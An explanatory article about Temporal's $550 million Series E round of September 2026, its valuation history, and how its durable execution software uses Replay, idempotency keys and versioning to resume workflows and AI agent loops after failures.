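# Temporal's $550 million funding round of September 2026 and its software for AI agents

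## What did Temporal announce in September 2026, and what does the company do?

On September 14, 2026, Temporal Technologies, a software company near Seattle, announced that it had raised $550 million at a valuation of $12.55 billion, up from $5 billion seven months earlier. Temporal makes software that records each step of a running program so that the program can continue from where it stopped after a crash or an outage. Customers have long used it for jobs like payments, sign-ups and order handling. More and more of them now use it for AI agents, and Temporal gives this demand as the main reason for the round. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result.

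The round is a Series E (startups' successive venture rounds are labeled by letter). Temporal says it will spend the money on its global operations, the core components of its software, and reliability and security work that large customers keep requesting. It did not say how much it will spend on any of these. Its staff has doubled in a year to 570 people, so the round amounts to almost $1 million per employee.

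Accounts differ slightly on who led the round. Temporal says that Lightspeed co-led it with Wellington Management, Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives, and Tiger Global. *Temporal raises $550m to keep AI agents from breaking* (Dina, 2026) describes Lightspeed as the leader and the other three as co-leads. *Software reliability specialist Temporal valued at $12.55B in $550M round* (Deutscher, 2026), published on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, names only Lightspeed and Wellington as co-leads and lists Goldman Sachs and Tiger Global among the other participants. Temporal is in the best position to know, and the difference matters little because all three accounts include all four firms as investors.

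T. Rowe Price and SV Angel also took part, as did earlier backers Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Index, Sapphire Ventures, Amplify and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Lightspeed and Tiger Global were also existing shareholders. Tiger Global had led the March 2025 round, and Lightspeed's *Announcing our Investment in Temporal* (2026) dates from the February round. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a company's price rises, so the participation of Wellington and Goldman Sachs, which are not in the published investor lists for earlier rounds, is probably better evidence that outsiders accepted the price.

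### What the valuation measures

Temporal's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. *Temporal Technologies IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, showed no filing for a public listing as of August 2026. The $12.55 billion valuation is therefore the price per share that the company and its new investors negotiated, multiplied by the total number of shares.

Pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new cash arrives. Post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. If a company with a pre-money valuation of $8 million raises $2 million, its post-money valuation is $10 million and the new investors own 20% of it. Someone who mistook the $8 million for the post-money valuation would calculate the new investors' stake as 25%.

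Temporal did not say in its announcement whether the $12.55 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money, but it is probably post-money. On August 18, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Temporal was seeking about $500 million. According to The Next Web's *Temporal is in talks to raise $500mn at a $12bn valuation*, Bloomberg's figure for the valuation was $12 billion or more "before the new money". A Chinese finance site's report on the same talks, 金融界's *传AI初创公司Temporal正洽谈新一轮融资 投前估值至少达120亿美元* (2026), also uses the word for "pre-money" in its headline. A pre-money valuation of $12 billion plus the $550 million that Temporal eventually raised is exactly $12.55 billion.

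It would be odd for the excess over Bloomberg's reported minimum to equal the new cash exactly by coincidence, although the final pre-money valuation could have been a little above that minimum. The company's past practice also suggests that the new figure is post-money. Hughes (2026) called the $5 billion valuation "post-money" in the company's own post about the February round, *Temporal raises $300M Series D at a $5B valuation*, and Temporal (2025) used the same term for the $1.72 billion valuation of March 2025.

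If the $12.55 billion valuation is post-money, the new investors bought about 4.4% of the company (0.55/12.55). If it were pre-money, the total would be $13.1 billion and their stake about 4.2%. The distinction hardly affects ownership, but it matters more when comparing the round with the August reports. Dina writes that the final round beat those reports in both size and valuation. If the figure is post-money, however, investors put in $50 million more than Bloomberg had reported, but at the lowest valuation it had mentioned.

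The headline valuation may also be a bit high. In each earlier round for which Forge lists terms, investors received preferred shares with a 1x liquidation preference. If another company buys Temporal, holders of these shares can either take back what they paid, ahead of ordinary shareholders, or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the sale price. Employees' ordinary shares lack this protection and are worth somewhat less, but a valuation multiplies the price of the protected shares by the total number of shares. Forge's page predates the September round. If the new investors got the usual terms, the protection would matter to them if Temporal sold for less than roughly its valuation in that round.

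### What the software does

The Next Web uses the example of a travel company's program that [books a flight, updates a database and then emails the customer]. If the server fails just after the airline accepts the booking, the program restarts with no record of how far it got. If it starts over, the customer may end up with two seats. If it stops, the customer has a seat but no confirmation, and the company's database shows no sale.

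Programmers solved a simpler version of this problem decades ago. When all the data sits in one database, they can group several changes into a transaction, and the database makes either all the changes or none. But the airline, the travel company and the email provider each run their own systems, so no single database covers all three. When Temporal announced its Series B round, it argued that large cloud applications had outgrown database transactions for this reason, and that developers were improvising with queues, extra databases and scheduled jobs. Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026), which introduces an interview with one of the founders, describes similar homemade layers of retries, timeouts and saved checkpoints, and calls them brittle.

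Temporal's product replaces much of that custom code. The developer writes the sequence of steps in an ordinary programming language, and Temporal logs each step as it finishes. After a crash, a working process resumes the job using Replay, which reruns the code but takes the results of finished steps from the log. In the travel example, the log already holds the airline's confirmation, so the program goes on to the database and the email without booking a second seat. This is called durable execution, which means recording a program's progress as it runs so that it can continue after a failure without repeating completed steps.

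Deutscher notes that developers can also set how many times a program retries a failed step. The same record that protects a program against crashes also lets it pause for days. For example, a program can wait for a manager to approve a purchase and continue when the approval comes, even if there is an outage in the meantime.

This would appeal to people who build agents, because an agent may work for hours or days and call on many outside systems. Temporal's chief executive, Samar Abbas, said that "every additional step creates another place to fail." In a hypothetical job where each step independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of finishing without a failure is about 99% with ten steps but only about 37% with a thousand. Starting over after each failure is therefore tolerable for a short job but impractical for a long one. It also costs money, since every repeated call to a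 language model adds to the bill.

Abbas went further in a press release that GeekWire quoted in February 2026, saying that agents fail because of the systems around them, not because the models aren't good enough. This is a sales pitch, and it oversimplifies. If a model picks the wrong flight, durable execution will still carry the booking through. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an explainer published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website in November 2026, devotes a whole part to the difference between durability and correctness. Temporal does not build or train AI models, and it cannot control the quality of an agent's decisions.

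### Free software and a paid service

Temporal's core software is open source, so anyone can read, run and change the code. Biswas (2025), in the Reuters report *Temporal Technologies raises $146 million at $1.7 billion valuation*, says it uses the MIT License. This is among the most permissive licenses in common use, and it lets a company build the code into its own commercial product without paying Temporal.

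The income comes from Temporal Cloud, a managed cloud service, meaning that customers pay to use software that the vendor runs on its own machines. Somewhat unusually, Temporal hosts only the part of the system that keeps the records and hands out tasks. The Workers, the processes that run the customer's own code, normally stay on the customer's machines. So when a travel company uses Temporal Cloud, its own servers still contact the airline, and Temporal's servers track what has happened and what should come next.

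Customers who don't want to pay Temporal can, in principle, run the free version instead, but they then have to operate the record-keeping system themselves and keep it from failing. The investors are betting that many companies would rather pay. Temporal says more than 4,300 already do, and people who spoke to Bloomberg named OpenAI as the largest paying customer.

### Where the software came from

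The idea is much older than the current interest in agents. Between them, Temporal's founders, Abbas and Maxim Fateev, had worked on three earlier systems of the same kind at three large companies.

According to Temporal, Fateev led work at Amazon on messaging infrastructure that helped lay the groundwork for Amazon's Simple Queue Service, which lets one program leave messages for another to pick up. He went on to lead Amazon Simple Workflow Service, which keeps track of jobs made up of many tasks, whereas a queue only passes along single tasks. Abbas joined the team that released the workflow service to the public in 2012.

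Abbas then moved to Microsoft and co-created the Durable Task Framework, an open-source toolkit for writing long-running, multi-step programs. Microsoft later built Azure Durable Functions, a commercial cloud product, on it. The two founders met again at Uber, where they built Cadence. Uber released Cadence as open source in 2017, and Temporal says it grew to more than 100 uses inside Uber in three years. Abbas and Fateev left in 2019 to start Temporal. The Next Web describes Cadence as Temporal's technical predecessor.

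This history supports the company's claim that it did not invent a product to suit the AI boom. The founders' earlier employers also own systems built on much the same idea, so the idea alone can't explain the price. Its novelty can't explain the price either, since investors showed little excitement about it for several years.

### How the price rose

Temporal raised $6.75 million in late 2019 at a valuation of $22.5 million, according to Forge, and $18.7 million in October 2020 at about $82 million. Sequoia led the second round. Temporal's valuation passed $1.5 billion in February 2022, near the end of a boom in technology investing, and then barely moved for three years.

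| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation | Change in valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Series B | about $100 million | just over $1.5 billion | |
| February 2023 | Further Series B money | $75 million | $1.5–1.6 billion | little or none |
| March 2025 | Series C | $146 million | $1.72 billion | up about 9% |
| October 2025 | Tender offer | $105 million | $2.5 billion | up 45% |
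| February 2026 | Series D | $300 million | $5 billion | up 100% |
| September 2026 | Series E | $550 million | $12.55 billion | up 151% |

Sources differ on Temporal's funding rounds in 2022 and 2023. Biswas lists no round between February 2022 and March 2025. Forge combines the 2022 and 2023 rounds into a single $180 million Series B entry dated February 2023, while Premier Alts' *Temporal*, a data vendor's page, lists them separately. All three put the valuation between $1.5 billion and $1.6 billion.

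AIM Research's *Temporal Secures $146M in Series C As AI-Driven Microservices Take Center Stage* mentions reports that the valuation had dipped to as low as $880 million before the 2023 round, but says the company never confirmed the figure. Neither Forge nor Premier Alts lists a funding round at that price. A dip would not have been surprising in 2022, when the value of technology companies fell widely, but without a known transaction at that price, the figure is best left out of the series of valuations.

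Even without it, those years were worse for shareholders than the valuations suggest. The company's valuation rose about 9% between the Series B and the Series C, which Abbas described at the time as "a little bit up — a very little bit." But the price per share fell about 14%, from $11.46 to $9.88 according to Forge, because the number of shares grew faster than the valuation. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 138 million shares at the Series B and 174 million at the Series C. The Series C investors account for fewer than 15 million of the difference. Most of the rest was presumably stock for employees, though Forge does not break it down.

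Temporal's valuation then rose sharply. In October 2025, GIC led a $105 million tender offer, together with Tiger Global and Index, that valued the company at $2.5 billion. In a tender offer, investors offer to buy shares from existing holders, so the money went to the sellers rather than to Temporal. Temporal presented the deal as a way for long-serving employees to turn some of their stock into cash. About 4.2% of the company changed hands, nearly as large a stake as the September 2026 investors bought. Because Temporal issued no new shares, the $105 million doesn't count toward the total it has raised. Forge puts that total at $651 million through February 2026. The September round brings it to about $1.2 billion and accounts for almost half of it.

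In January 2026, three months after the tender offer, Bloomberg's *Temporal in Talks to Double Valuation to $5 Billion as AI Booms* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead a round that would double Temporal's valuation to $5 billion. The firm led that round in February, at $22.63 per share. In September, Temporal raised its Series E at a valuation of $12.55 billion, more than seven times its valuation at the Series C about eighteen months earlier.

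The gain per share was smaller, as it had been before. Existing shareholders' gain is best measured from February's post-money valuation of $5 billion to September's pre-money valuation of $12 billion, a 2.4-fold increase, because the $550 million of new cash is not a gain for anybody. If the number of shares had stayed the same, the price of one share would have risen from $22.63 to about $54. A company hiring this fast was probably also granting stock, so the true figure is likely somewhat lower.

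## How does the software let a program resume after a failure?

Temporal resumes a program through Replay, which reruns the code using the saved results of finished steps. For this to work, developers have to write the coordinating code so that it follows the same sequence of steps every time it runs, and make any step that interacts with outside systems safe to repeat. Much of the difficulty of using Temporal well comes from meeting these two requirements.

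### Who runs what

A Temporal application has three parts that communicate over a network. The Client is a library inside the customer's other software, such as a pizza shop's website, and it sends requests, such as to start an order or check its status. The Workers run the developer's code, and the Temporal Service is the record-keeping system.

The Service's components include a front end that receives all requests, a history component that records what has happened in each run, and a matching component that manages the task queues, which are lists of jobs waiting for a Worker. The Service keeps its records in a database, so they survive if the Service crashes. Companies that host the Service themselves can use Cassandra, MySQL, PostgreSQL or SQLite, according to Temporal.

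Workers request jobs from the Service, so when a Worker fails, it stops making requests and the next job goes to one that is still running. Workers have traditionally run continuously, but they can now also run on services like AWS Lambda, which supply computing power only when there is work to do.

Developers divide their code into Workflows and Activities. A Workflow sets out the order of the steps, including loops, conditions and waits. An Activity is a step that interacts with systems outside the program, such as charging a card, querying a database or calling a language model. After a crash, Replay reruns Workflow code but not finished Activities.

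### A pizza order

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* follows a pizza order through a Workflow of about 40 lines of code. (Go is a programming language, and an SDK is a library for building on a product.) The Workflow adds up the pizza prices and looks up the distance to the customer. It rejects delivery orders if the customer is more than 25 kilometers away. Otherwise it waits 30 minutes, fills in a bill, sends it and returns a confirmation.

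The Worker runs most of these lines without contacting the Service. It adds up the prices, compares the distance with the limit and fills in the bill in its own memory. Only four statements produce a Command, which is a message from the Worker to the Service specifying what should happen next. The Service turns each Command into one or more Events and adds them to the Event History, an append-only record of everything that has happened in the run.

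| Statement in the Workflow | Command | Resulting Events |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the distance | Schedule an Activity | Activity scheduled, started, completed |
| Wait 30 minutes | Start a timer | Timer started, timer fired |
| Send the bill | Schedule an Activity | Activity scheduled, started, completed |
| Return the confirmation | Complete the Workflow | Workflow completed |

When the Workflow code reaches the distance lookup, the Worker sends the Command and pauses the Workflow. The Service puts a job on a task queue, and a Worker, possibly a different one, takes the job, looks up the distance and reports the answer. The Service saves the answer in the Event History and then queues the Workflow to continue.

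The Service also records each Workflow Task, the stretch of Workflow code that runs between two such pauses. Temporal's Java tutorial *Develop code that durably executes* shows the full 16-Event history of a smaller program with one timer and one Activity. A second Activity would add three Events of its own and three for the Workflow Task that follows it, so the history of an uninterrupted pizza order should have 22 Events.

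### What happens when a Worker dies

Suppose the Worker crashes just after the 30-minute wait, while it is filling in the bill. The Service receives no notice of the crash, but when the Workflow Task is still unfinished after 10 seconds (the default), it records a timeout and puts a new Workflow Task on the queue. Another Worker picks this up and requests the Event History.

The new Worker then begins Replay. It runs the Workflow code from the first line, using the original order, which the Service saved in the first Event. It adds up the prices again. At the distance lookup, it creates the same Command as the first Worker, but checks it against the history instead of sending it. The two match, so the Worker takes the distance from the history without repeating the lookup. The history also shows that the timer has fired, so the code continues past the 30-minute wait immediately.

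The Worker now fills in the bill and reaches the statement that sends it. The history has no Events for this statement, so Replay is over and the Worker sends the statement's Command. The customer gets one bill, slightly late. If the Worker had failed during the 30-minute wait, the delay could have been shorter. Tenzer explains in *Temporal Fundamentals Part IV* that the Service maintains the timer, so no Worker has to keep running for it to fire.

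The Service never stored the total price, so the new Worker got it by doing the addition again. Common programming languages offer no general way to save a program's whole state at every step. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021) explain in *Durable Functions* that the state can be spread over variables, unfinished function calls and even outside libraries written in another language. A history of inputs and results avoids this problem, and developers can also read it to find out what went wrong.

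Their paper is a formal study of Microsoft's Durable Functions, which grew out of a toolkit that Temporal's chief executive co-created there. It proves that storing a history is equivalent to storing the program's state if the code is deterministic. The proof applies to an idealized model of Microsoft's product, so it doesn't show that Temporal's code is free of bugs. But it is good evidence that the basic method, which Temporal also uses, is sound.

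The model also covers a Worker that is slow but still running. A timeout can't distinguish this from a failure, so a second Worker may start the same job before the first finishes. In the model, the storage system accepts a Worker's result only if the stored record hasn't changed since that Worker began, so only one result is accepted even if both Workers finish.

### Why Workflow code must be deterministic

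Replay works only if the Workflow code is deterministic, meaning it issues the same Commands in the same order given the same input. The Worker uses this order to match each Command with its result in the history.

Temporal uses a program for a daily sales report to illustrate the problem. The program imports the sales data and then picks a random number from 0 to 99. If the number is 50 or more, the program waits four hours before producing the report. Otherwise it produces the report immediately.

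On the first run the number is 84, so the program starts a timer and the Service records it. When a failure forces a Replay, the number is 14, so the code skips the wait and goes straight to the report. The Worker then creates a Command to schedule an Activity where the history shows a timer. It can no longer match the recorded results to the steps, and Replay stops.

A bug like this is easy to miss in testing, because the program works correctly until something triggers a Replay. Even then, the bug has no effect about half the time, because the second number falls on the same side of 50 as the first.

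The Java tutorial also warns developers against reading the system clock, managing threads directly, or looping over a collection that has no fixed order. Like random numbers, these operations could make the code take a different path the second time. Temporal's SDKs provide replacements for some of them, such as a clock function that is safe to use in Workflow code. Anything that depends on an outside system belongs in an Activity. Temporal records the Activity's result in the history, so it stays the same on every Replay.

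By default, Temporal treats a mismatch as a temporary fault in the current Workflow Task and keeps retrying the task instead of failing the Workflow. The sales report might recover by luck, since each retry picks a new number. This policy lets developers fix the code and restart the Workers, after which the Workflow continues without losing its progress, but it also means a Workflow can be stuck for a long time without reporting a failure. The Java SDK writes a warning to the Worker's log, and someone has to be watching for it.

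### Changing the code while a Workflow is running

A change to the code can cause the same fault. Suppose the pizza shop adds an Activity between the distance lookup and the 30-minute wait to award loyalty points. An order placed just before the change has a timer at that point in its history. If a Worker replays the order with the new code, it creates a Command to schedule an Activity instead, and Replay stops. Retrying can't help, because the new code will produce the same mismatch every time.

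Temporal's list of changes that break running Workflows includes adding, removing, or reordering Activities or timers. Developers can safely change log messages, the code inside an Activity, and settings such as an Activity's timeout. But the list isn't complete, and some breaking changes look harmless. For example, if the shop cut its delivery limit from 25 kilometers to 10, an order from 15 kilometers away that was already in its 30-minute wait would break, because on Replay the new code would reject it even though it had already passed the check according to the history.

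Such problems seem to be common. Jones (2026) reports running into them while moving some personal projects to Temporal, and calls them "a fairly common problem" in *Safe deployments with Temporal Worker Versioning on Kubernetes*, a post on Temporal's own blog. The longer a Workflow runs, the more likely somebody is to change the code before it finishes, so a subscription that may run for years is at greater risk than a pizza order that takes half an hour.

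The traditional solution is patching, in which the developer keeps both versions of the code in the Workflow and adds a condition to choose between them. When an order takes the new path, the Worker adds a marker to its history. An order that had already passed that point has no marker, so on Replay it takes the old path. According to Temporal's *Versioning*, once the old orders are gone, the developer deletes the old code and marks the patch as deprecated, then later removes the patch too. With several changes in progress, the Workflow can become hard to read. Chavis (2026), in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, says that patches "accumulate into real code complexity."

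Temporal now recommends a different method for most teams. Worker Versioning, which became generally available in March 2026, labels each Worker with the version of the code that it runs. Developers then choose one of two behaviors for each type of Workflow:

- A Pinned Workflow stays on the version where it started until it finishes. It needs no patches, but the company has to keep Workers with the old code running until the last such Workflow is done.
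- An Auto-Upgrade Workflow moves to new code as the company rolls it out. The company can shut down old Workers sooner, but developers still have to patch any change that would break Replay.

The choice depends on how long a Workflow lasts compared with how often the company releases new code. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning for order processing, which takes minutes, and upgrading for subscription billing, which can span several releases. Pinning suits the pizza shop because its old Workers would finish their remaining Workflows within an hour or so of a release.

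Whichever method they use, developers can check a change before releasing it by running a replay test, which runs the new code against the histories of real Workflows. The test fails if the code produces a Command that doesn't match the history. It covers only situations that occur in the chosen histories.

The sample code in Temporal's *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* selects up to 100 Workflows that started within the last ten hours. That would be fine for short Workflows such as pizza orders, but a company that copied the sample unchanged would leave out every Workflow that had been running for weeks, and those are the most likely to have started on older code. Companies also typically encrypt the data in their histories, and a developer's own machine may not be able to decrypt it. Temporal therefore focuses on running the test in the production environment, just before the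 new Workers start.

If a faulty change gets through anyway, an operator can fix the code and reset the stuck Workflow to an earlier point. Temporal copies the history up to that point into a new run and continues from there. The new run has no record of anything after that point, so the Workflow may repeat some Activities.

### Retries and double charges

Activities can fail for many ordinary reasons, such as a dropped network connection or a briefly overloaded server at a payment company. By default, Temporal retries a failed Activity until it succeeds, with growing pauses between attempts. Developers can limit the number of attempts or rule out retries for certain errors. The Service tracks the pauses, so the retry schedule survives if the Worker crashes.

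The main weakness of retries is that Temporal can't always detect whether an Activity has already done its work. Suppose a Worker charges the pizza customer's card but crashes before reporting back. The payment company has the money, but the Event History shows only that the Service scheduled the charge. It would look the same if the Worker had crashed before contacting the payment company. When the Activity's five-second time limit runs out, Temporal tries again and may charge the customer twice.

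The travel program in the previous section has the same weakness. If its server fails before the airline's confirmation reaches the Event History, Temporal will send the booking again, and the customer may get two seats.

A double charge can also happen without a crash. If the payment company takes six seconds to answer, the five-second limit passes and Temporal can start a second attempt while the first is still going through. A longer limit makes this less likely, but Temporal then takes longer to react when a Worker has crashed. For Activities that run for more than a few minutes, Temporal recommends a heartbeat, a regular message from the Worker showing that it is still making progress.

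Temporal's *Activity Definition* says that an Activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once," but that it may run several times. An Activity that charges a customer could therefore do so more than once, even though the Event History shows only one completed charge.

Morling, a software engineer who built a small durable execution system to see how it works, found the same gap as Temporal's in his own design. He considers the odds of a crash at the wrong moment "pretty small," which is surely right for a single payment, but a company that processes millions of payments should still expect it to happen sometimes.

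Theoretical work also shows that calls to outside services can be duplicated. Burckhardt and colleagues prove that faults never cause visible duplicates inside their model of Durable Functions, but they exclude outside calls from the proof for this reason. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021), a paper about a competing design, points out that the proof assumes all the relevant data is in a single store that the system manages and can update in one indivisible step. A payment company keeps its records in a different store, so the system can't save the charge and the note that it happened together.

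#### Making a step safe to repeat

The standard remedy is to make the Activity idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Some operations, such as setting a customer's address to a given value, are already idempotent, but adding $20 to a bill twice overcharges the customer.

Retrying a card charge safely requires help from the payment company. The Worker sends the request with an idempotency key, a unique label for that charge, and the payment company saves the key when it makes the charge. If another request arrives with the same key, the company ignores it as a duplicate. So if the first Worker crashes after charging the card, the retry doesn't charge it again. Most payment companies' systems accept these keys, according to Temporal, but an old internal system might not, and Temporal can't add the check from outside.

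Temporal suggests building the key from the run and Activity identifiers because these stay the same across retries. But Tenzer points out that the run identifier can change during the life of a Workflow. A reset, for instance, starts a new run. If an operator reset a pizza order to a point before the charge, the second charge would have a new key and the payment company would accept it. A key based on the shop's order number would prevent this, as long as each order involves only one charge.

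The size of an Activity affects how much work Temporal repeats after a failure. If one Activity reads a database, calls another service and writes a file, a failure in the last step makes Temporal repeat all three. If each step is a separate Activity, Temporal repeats only the step that failed, but the Event History is longer.

A customer can also cause duplicates by double-clicking the order button. If the website gives each click its own random Workflow ID, Temporal will process two orders. *What is idempotency?* (Tenzer and Smith, 2024) recommends using an identifier from the business, such as an order number. Temporal then won't start a second Workflow while one with the same ID is running, and developers can extend this protection for some time after the first has finished.

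If an outside service doesn't support keys, developers can tell Temporal to attempt the Activity only once. This prevents duplicates caused by retries, but the step may not happen at all. Tenzer and Smith suggest following it with a second Activity that checks the outcome. In their example, a Workflow tries to create a ticket, looks for the ticket, and tries again only if it isn't there. This is an improvement, but the Workflow may still create a second ticket if the first request is slow and the check runs before the ticket appears.

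#### Undoing earlier steps

Idempotency doesn't help when one step succeeds and a later one fails permanently. A travel program might book a flight and then find that every hotel is full. No database transaction covers both the airline and the hotel, so the developer writes a compensating step that cancels the flight.

Temporal makes this easier in two ways. If an Activity fails permanently, the Workflow receives an error and can respond to it, according to a reply in *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, a thread on Temporal's community forum. The Workflow also survives crashes, so if a Worker dies halfway through the cancellations, the rest still get done. However, a compensating step is an ordinary Activity, and Temporal may run it twice too, so a refund needs an idempotency key just as a charge does.

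Some steps can't be fully undone. A refund may take days to arrive, and nobody can unsend an email. It therefore helps to leave the irreversible part as late as possible. In Temporal's *Idempotent distributed transactions*, a payment Workflow blocks the amount in the customer's account before sending the transfer instruction. If the payment network rejects the transfer, the Workflow releases the block, and no money has left the account.

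### How long one run can last

A Workflow can run for any length of time, but Temporal limits the size of its history, partly because a Worker may have to replay all of it. A program that waits a year for a subscription to expire adds only a few Events to its history.

According to Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits*, one run can have at most 51,200 Events or 50 MB of history. The Service issues warnings from 10,240 Events or 10 MB and terminates the run if it exceeds the maximum. Temporal's *Events and Event History* also lists a limit of 10,000 Signals, which are messages sent into a running Workflow, such as a manager's approval.

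The 22-Event pizza order is far below these limits. In the pattern above, each Activity adds about six Events if the Workflow runs them one at a time, so the warnings would begin after about 1,700 Activities and the Service would terminate the run after about 8,500. Failed attempts barely affect the count, because the Service doesn't add new Events for each retry.

Programs that handle a lot of data will reach the 50 MB size limit before the limit of 51,200 Events, because the history includes the inputs and results of every Activity. An average of more than about 1 KB per Event is enough for this to happen. Tenzer gives a limit of 2 MB for a single input or result, so 25 results of that size would fill the history. He recommends storing large data elsewhere and passing only a reference to it through the Workflow.

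Long-running programs get around the limits with a feature called Continue-As-New. It closes the current run and immediately starts another with the same Workflow ID and an empty history. The developer chooses what to carry over. Temporal's *Continue-As-New Pattern* gives the example of a program that works through a long list of records in batches. At the end of a batch, it passes on its position in the list and the number of records processed so far, which is all the new run needs from the old one. The SDK indicates when the history is getting large, so developers don't have to count Events.

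Microsoft's Durable Functions has a feature with the same name and purpose. Burckhardt and colleagues give the same reason for it, which is that the history of a program that repeats forever would otherwise grow without limit.

Continue-As-New takes some care. If a manager's approval arrives just before the switch and the old run hasn't processed it, the approval is lost unless the developer passes it to the new run. A Workflow can also start child Workflows to share the work, and by default Temporal terminates these when the parent's run closes. The old history goes into a separate archive, so Continue-As-New is a poor fit for tasks such as compliance audits, where the full record has to stay together.

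The switch to a new run is also a convenient time to change the code. The new run starts with an empty history, so there is nothing to replay and the new code can't conflict with what the old code did, although it must still be able to read the data that the old run passes on. Since March 2026, Temporal has offered this as a preview feature for Pinned Workflows. Each run stays on one version of the code, and the next run can begin on the latest version. A Workflow that lasts for years can then receive new code regularly without patches, and the company running it can shut down its old Workers after each switch.

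## How does an AI agent run on it?

An agent runs on Temporal as a Workflow that contains a loop. Every call to the language model is an Activity, and so is every use of a tool that reads or changes something outside the program. Temporal records the result of each Activity, so if the agent's Worker crashes, another one can continue from that record without paying for the same model answers again.

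### The agent loop

In *Building Durable, Production-Ready Agents with OpenAI SDK and Temporal*, a workshop for programmers, Davis (2025), who works at Temporal, builds a small agent that looks up weather alerts. In one run, the user asks for alerts at their current location. The program sends this goal to a language model with instructions and a description of three tools. The model returns a request for the tool that finds the computer's internet address. The program runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

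The model next requests the tool that turns the address into a US state, and then the one that fetches that state's alerts. The location was New York, which had no alerts. On the fourth call, the model writes an answer for the user instead of requesting a tool, and the loop ends. The developer wrote only the loop and the tools, and the model determined the order of the steps, whereas the developer of a pizza shop's Workflow writes that order in advance.

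Davis first programs this loop by hand and then replaces it with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library that supplies the loop. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, developed with OpenAI, became generally available in May 2026. It lets developers write ordinary Agents SDK code inside a Workflow and turns each model call into an Activity.

| Part of the loop | Where it runs | What Temporal records |
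|---|---|---|
| Receive the goal | Start of the Workflow | The goal |
| Call the model | Activity | The conversation sent and the model's answer |
| Read the answer and pick out the requested tool | Workflow code | Nothing |
| Use the tool | Activity, if the developer sets it up as one | The tool's input and result |
| Add the result to the conversation and repeat | Workflow code | Nothing |

Tools are easier to get wrong than model calls. If a developer gives the agent an ordinary Python function as a tool, the function runs inside the Workflow, so it runs again on every Replay. That is fine for a tool that adds up prices, but one that queries a database could return something different the second time, so the developer has to define it as an Activity. The model provider runs some other tools, such as OpenAI's web search, on its own servers during the model call. They need no setup, but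 if Temporal has to retry the model call, those tools run again too.

The integration doesn't support two of the SDK's tools, one for running commands on the local machine and one for operating a computer's screen. Both rely on a single process that keeps running, but a Workflow can move between Workers. Temporal instead offers a sandbox, a separate machine where the agent can run commands and edit files. Each command is its own Activity, so an agent that loses its Worker can continue in the same sandbox.

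This feature is still a pre-release, and its simplest version is unsafe for real use because it runs commands on the Worker's machine and gives them access to the Worker's settings, including the secret key for OpenAI's service. Temporal recommends that version only for local development with trusted prompts.

This recording slows the agent a little. Davis estimates that it adds tens of milliseconds per Activity, depending on where the Temporal Service is. An agent with 30 Activities would take a second or two longer at most, which hardly matters in a job that takes minutes or days but could be too much for a live voice conversation.

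### Why the model's changing answers don't break Replay

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. The Workflow code that acts on the answer must be deterministic, but the model doesn't have to be, because the model call is an Activity. During Replay, the Worker takes the model's original answer from the Event History instead of calling the model again. The loop therefore reads the same tool request and creates the same Command as before.

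Davis demonstrated this by stopping the only Worker partway through the location question. The first model call and the address lookup had finished, and the second model call was in progress. With no Worker running, Temporal's web page still showed the Workflow and its unfinished step. When Davis started a Worker again, the agent continued to the end. Davis then repeated the test with the OpenAI integration and got the same result. These vendor demonstrations cover one kind of failure, so they show that the mechanism works but not how reliable it is under heavy use.

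The longer the job, the more model calls Temporal can avoid repeating after a crash. In Davis's hypothetical example, a job crashes on its 1,352nd model call, and Temporal could reuse the 1,351 earlier answers, including any mistaken ones.

If a model call was in progress during the crash, the Event History contains no answer from it, so Temporal makes the call again and the customer may pay twice. The second answer may differ from the first, but this doesn't affect Replay because the program never acted on the first answer.

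Time limits can cause the same waste without a crash. The integration gives each model call 60 seconds by default. If a model needs 90 seconds to work through a hard problem, Temporal treats the call as failed and tries again, and the next attempt may be just as slow. Developers who use slow models therefore need to raise the limit.

### An agent that fails at step 9

A hypothetical agent needs 14 steps to finish a task. In each of the first 13, the model requests a tool, which does something in the outside world, such as reserving a room or sending a message. In the last step, the model writes a report. An uninterrupted run has 14 model calls and 13 tool calls. In this example, the tool call in step 9 fails.

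If the program has saved nothing, it has to start again and repeat the nine model calls and eight tool calls it had already completed.

| | Start again | Continue with Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated model calls | 9 | 0 |
| Repeated tool calls that had already succeeded | 8 | 0 |
| New attempts at the failed tool call | 1 | 1 |
| Total model calls by the end | 23 | 14 |

Temporal retries the failed tool call. If the Worker crashed, another Worker then replays the loop, using the nine model answers and eight tool results from the history. That Worker adds the new result for step 9 and makes the tenth model call.

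A run that starts again makes 64% more model calls than an uninterrupted one. The cost probably rises by less, because the program sends the whole conversation so far with each call, and the repeated calls are the early, shorter ones. If every step adds the same amount of text, the nine repeated calls add about 43% to the text the model processes.

The repeated side effects are probably the bigger problem. An idempotency key protects against a second attempt at the same action, but a model that starts over may choose a different action, such as reserving a room at another hotel. That hotel would treat the request as a new booking, and the customer would end up with two rooms. With Temporal, the model's first choice stays in the record and the agent continues from it.

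The retry in step 9 can still duplicate an action if the tool isn't idempotent, but in this example Temporal reduces the number of actions at risk from nine to one.

If the model requests a room for February 30, the hotel's system will reject every attempt. The developer should disable retries for errors like this and add the error message to the conversation, so that the model can request a different date.

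The table compares using Temporal with saving nothing. Many agent frameworks can save their own checkpoints, so the table overstates the benefit for customers who already use one.

### How an agent waits for a person

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks the procurement manager to approve the price. It waits two days for the manager, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent is busy for only a tiny part of this time.

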